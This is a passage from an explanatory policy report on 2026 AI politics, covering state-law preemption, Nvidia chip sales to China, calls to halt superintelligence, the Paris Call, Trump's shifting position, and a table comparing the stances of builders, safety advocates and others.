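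No national law has settled the matter yet. In September, 26 attorneys general from both parties asked Congress to regulate AI quickly while preserving state oversight, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans with Comprehensive Framework* (2026). Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects their control could produce a federal standard but won't end the patchwork of state laws. Trump's veto can also block any bill that lacks a two-thirds majority in both chambers.

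### Selling advanced chips to China

The United States has restricted sales of its most powerful AI chips to China since 2022. Nvidia responded by designing weaker chips for the Chinese market, including the H20. The Trump administration stopped H20 sales in April 2025, then allowed them again that summer in return for 15 percent of the revenue. In December, Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200, which has about six times the H20's processing power, to "approved customers" in China, and he wanted the government to receive 25 percent.

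The Commerce Department set the terms in a January 2026 rule. Officials would judge each license application for chips of this class separately, instead of presuming that they should refuse it. A laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, buyers had to show that they had security procedures, and sellers had to show that American customers would not face a shortage. China could receive at most half as many of a given chip as American customers had bought. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained under the stricter policy.

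David Sacks and Nvidia's Jensen Huang support selling chips to China. They argue that Chinese companies will keep building on American technology if they can buy it, and that a ban would give Huawei a protected market and the money to catch up. The American Conservative notes that the American Enterprise Institute and the Hudson Institute, which are otherwise friendly to AI, oppose the sales. Both institutes see computing power as an American advantage that the country shouldn't sell.

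Many safety advocates side with these hawks. They want few developers to be able to build a dangerous system, and some share Leopold Aschenbrenner's hope that a long American lead would leave time for caution. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who shares the builders' hopes and the safety advocates' fears, compared the sales in January 2026 to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. But a safety advocate who thinks only a treaty with China can prevent a catastrophe might accept the sales, giving up some of the lead to make that treaty easier to get.

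The evidence favors opponents of the sales in the short run. Huawei makes too few chips to replace many of those that a ban would keep out of China. The limit in the January rule was also generous. If China bought all it was allowed, American customers would get only two H200s for every one sent to China, compared with an overall American advantage in computing power of about seven to one. The effect on that overall advantage would be smaller, because American companies were by then buying mostly Blackwell chips.

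The argument for selling chips to China is stronger over a ten-year horizon, because a ban gives Chinese companies a reason to build their own. But the Chinese government may want them to do so anyway. The *Financial Times* reported in September 2025 that China's internet regulator had told the country's largest technology companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia made for them. If the government will insist on independence whatever the United States does, selling chips gives the United States little influence.

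Sacks and the hawks both want America to win, so better estimates of how fast Huawei would grow with and without American competition might change either side's mind, though Nvidia would still have its own reason to sell. Congress was considering bills on chip exports before the midterm elections. Some had advanced, but none had become law.

### Calls to halt or jointly govern superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organized the 2023 pause letter, published a much stronger demand. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in".

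Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton signed, as did Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck. Other signatories included Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser; Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff; Paolo Benanti, a friar who has advised the Vatican on AI; and Prince Harry. The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign.

The institute included all of these people's concerns in a short preamble, which mentioned people losing their economic value, freedom, dignity and control, as well as extinction and threats to national security. Prince Harry gave a humanist's reason, writing that AI should "serve humanity, not replace it". The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained about AI that imitates people and preys on children to sell advertising.

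The two conditions satisfy different people. Proof that superintelligence would be safe should remove a safety advocate's main objection, but it might leave Benanti or Bannon as opposed as before, and they could still invoke the condition of public support. That condition resembles Olle Häggström's demand for informed consent, and builders can raise the same objection to both.

The wording hides some disagreements too. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed, described the statement as a proposal to require adequate safety measures rather than a ban in the usual sense. Eliezer Yudkowsky's supporters think no such measures exist for current methods. The statement doesn't specify how much agreement among scientists would be enough, who would measure public support or what would happen to a country that ignored the prohibition. People can sign it without choosing between licensing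 and a treaty enforced by threats.

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of November 9, 2026. Unlike most signatories of the 2025 statement, they could act on what they signed, but they promised very little. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that they agreed to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

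Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). He can't make them do it, and a framework without the United States and China would do little to persuade a government that would slow down only if its main rival did.

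### Trump's changing position

At the start of 2026, Trump opposed nearly all restraints that states placed on AI companies, and some that the companies placed on themselves. On February 27 his administration declared Anthropic a threat to the national security supply chain and barred it from government contracts. Dispatches reports that the company had refused to let the government use its models for domestic surveillance or for weapons beyond human control.

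According to Bullock, officials who had dismissed the security risks of AI began to take them seriously after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April. Trump then issued an order in June asking companies for early access to their strongest models. But on September 14, six days after Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic, Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. On October 4 he announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by national intelligence director Jay Clayton, according to the Washington Examiner.

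In early November, Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. On November 19 he told foreign leaders that the "bad elements" of AI needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

His tone has changed more than his policy. He asked for access to new models three months before the "hoax" remark and was still rejecting strong rules two months after it. The condition about China and the choice of an intelligence official to lead the task force suggest that he thinks about AI mainly as a geopolitical realist does. Voters' distrust of AI before the midterm elections may also have influenced him. The American Conservative says his views on AI are neither deeply rooted nor fixed, and reports that both the industry's allies and its populist critics are working hard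 to win him over, especially since Sacks left the White House.

### The stances compared

The table gives the position that each stance's concern supports, or that the stance's best-known members have taken. "No common position" means the concern doesn't determine a position.

| Stance | Preempting state AI laws | Selling advanced chips to China | Halting superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builders | Mostly for, though OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the Illinois law | Split: Sacks and Huang for, Amodei against | Mostly against |
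| Safety advocates | Against a broad freeze; split over a strong federal law that replaces state safety laws | Mostly against; some may put a treaty with China first | For restraint; split between a ban and licensing |
| Ethicists | Against | No common position | Split: some distrust the companies' plans, others consider the danger speculative |
| Humanists | Against | No common position | Mostly for, even if the system would be safe |
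| Skeptics | Split: Gary Marcus wants safety reviews, Yann LeCun opposes rules on research | No common position | Mostly against, as premature or unworkable |
| Geopolitical realists | Split: some fear a patchwork of rules, others think state safeguards do no harm to the contest | Split: most would deny China the chips, others would keep it dependent on them | Split: some would accept a verified agreement with China, others expect it to cheat |
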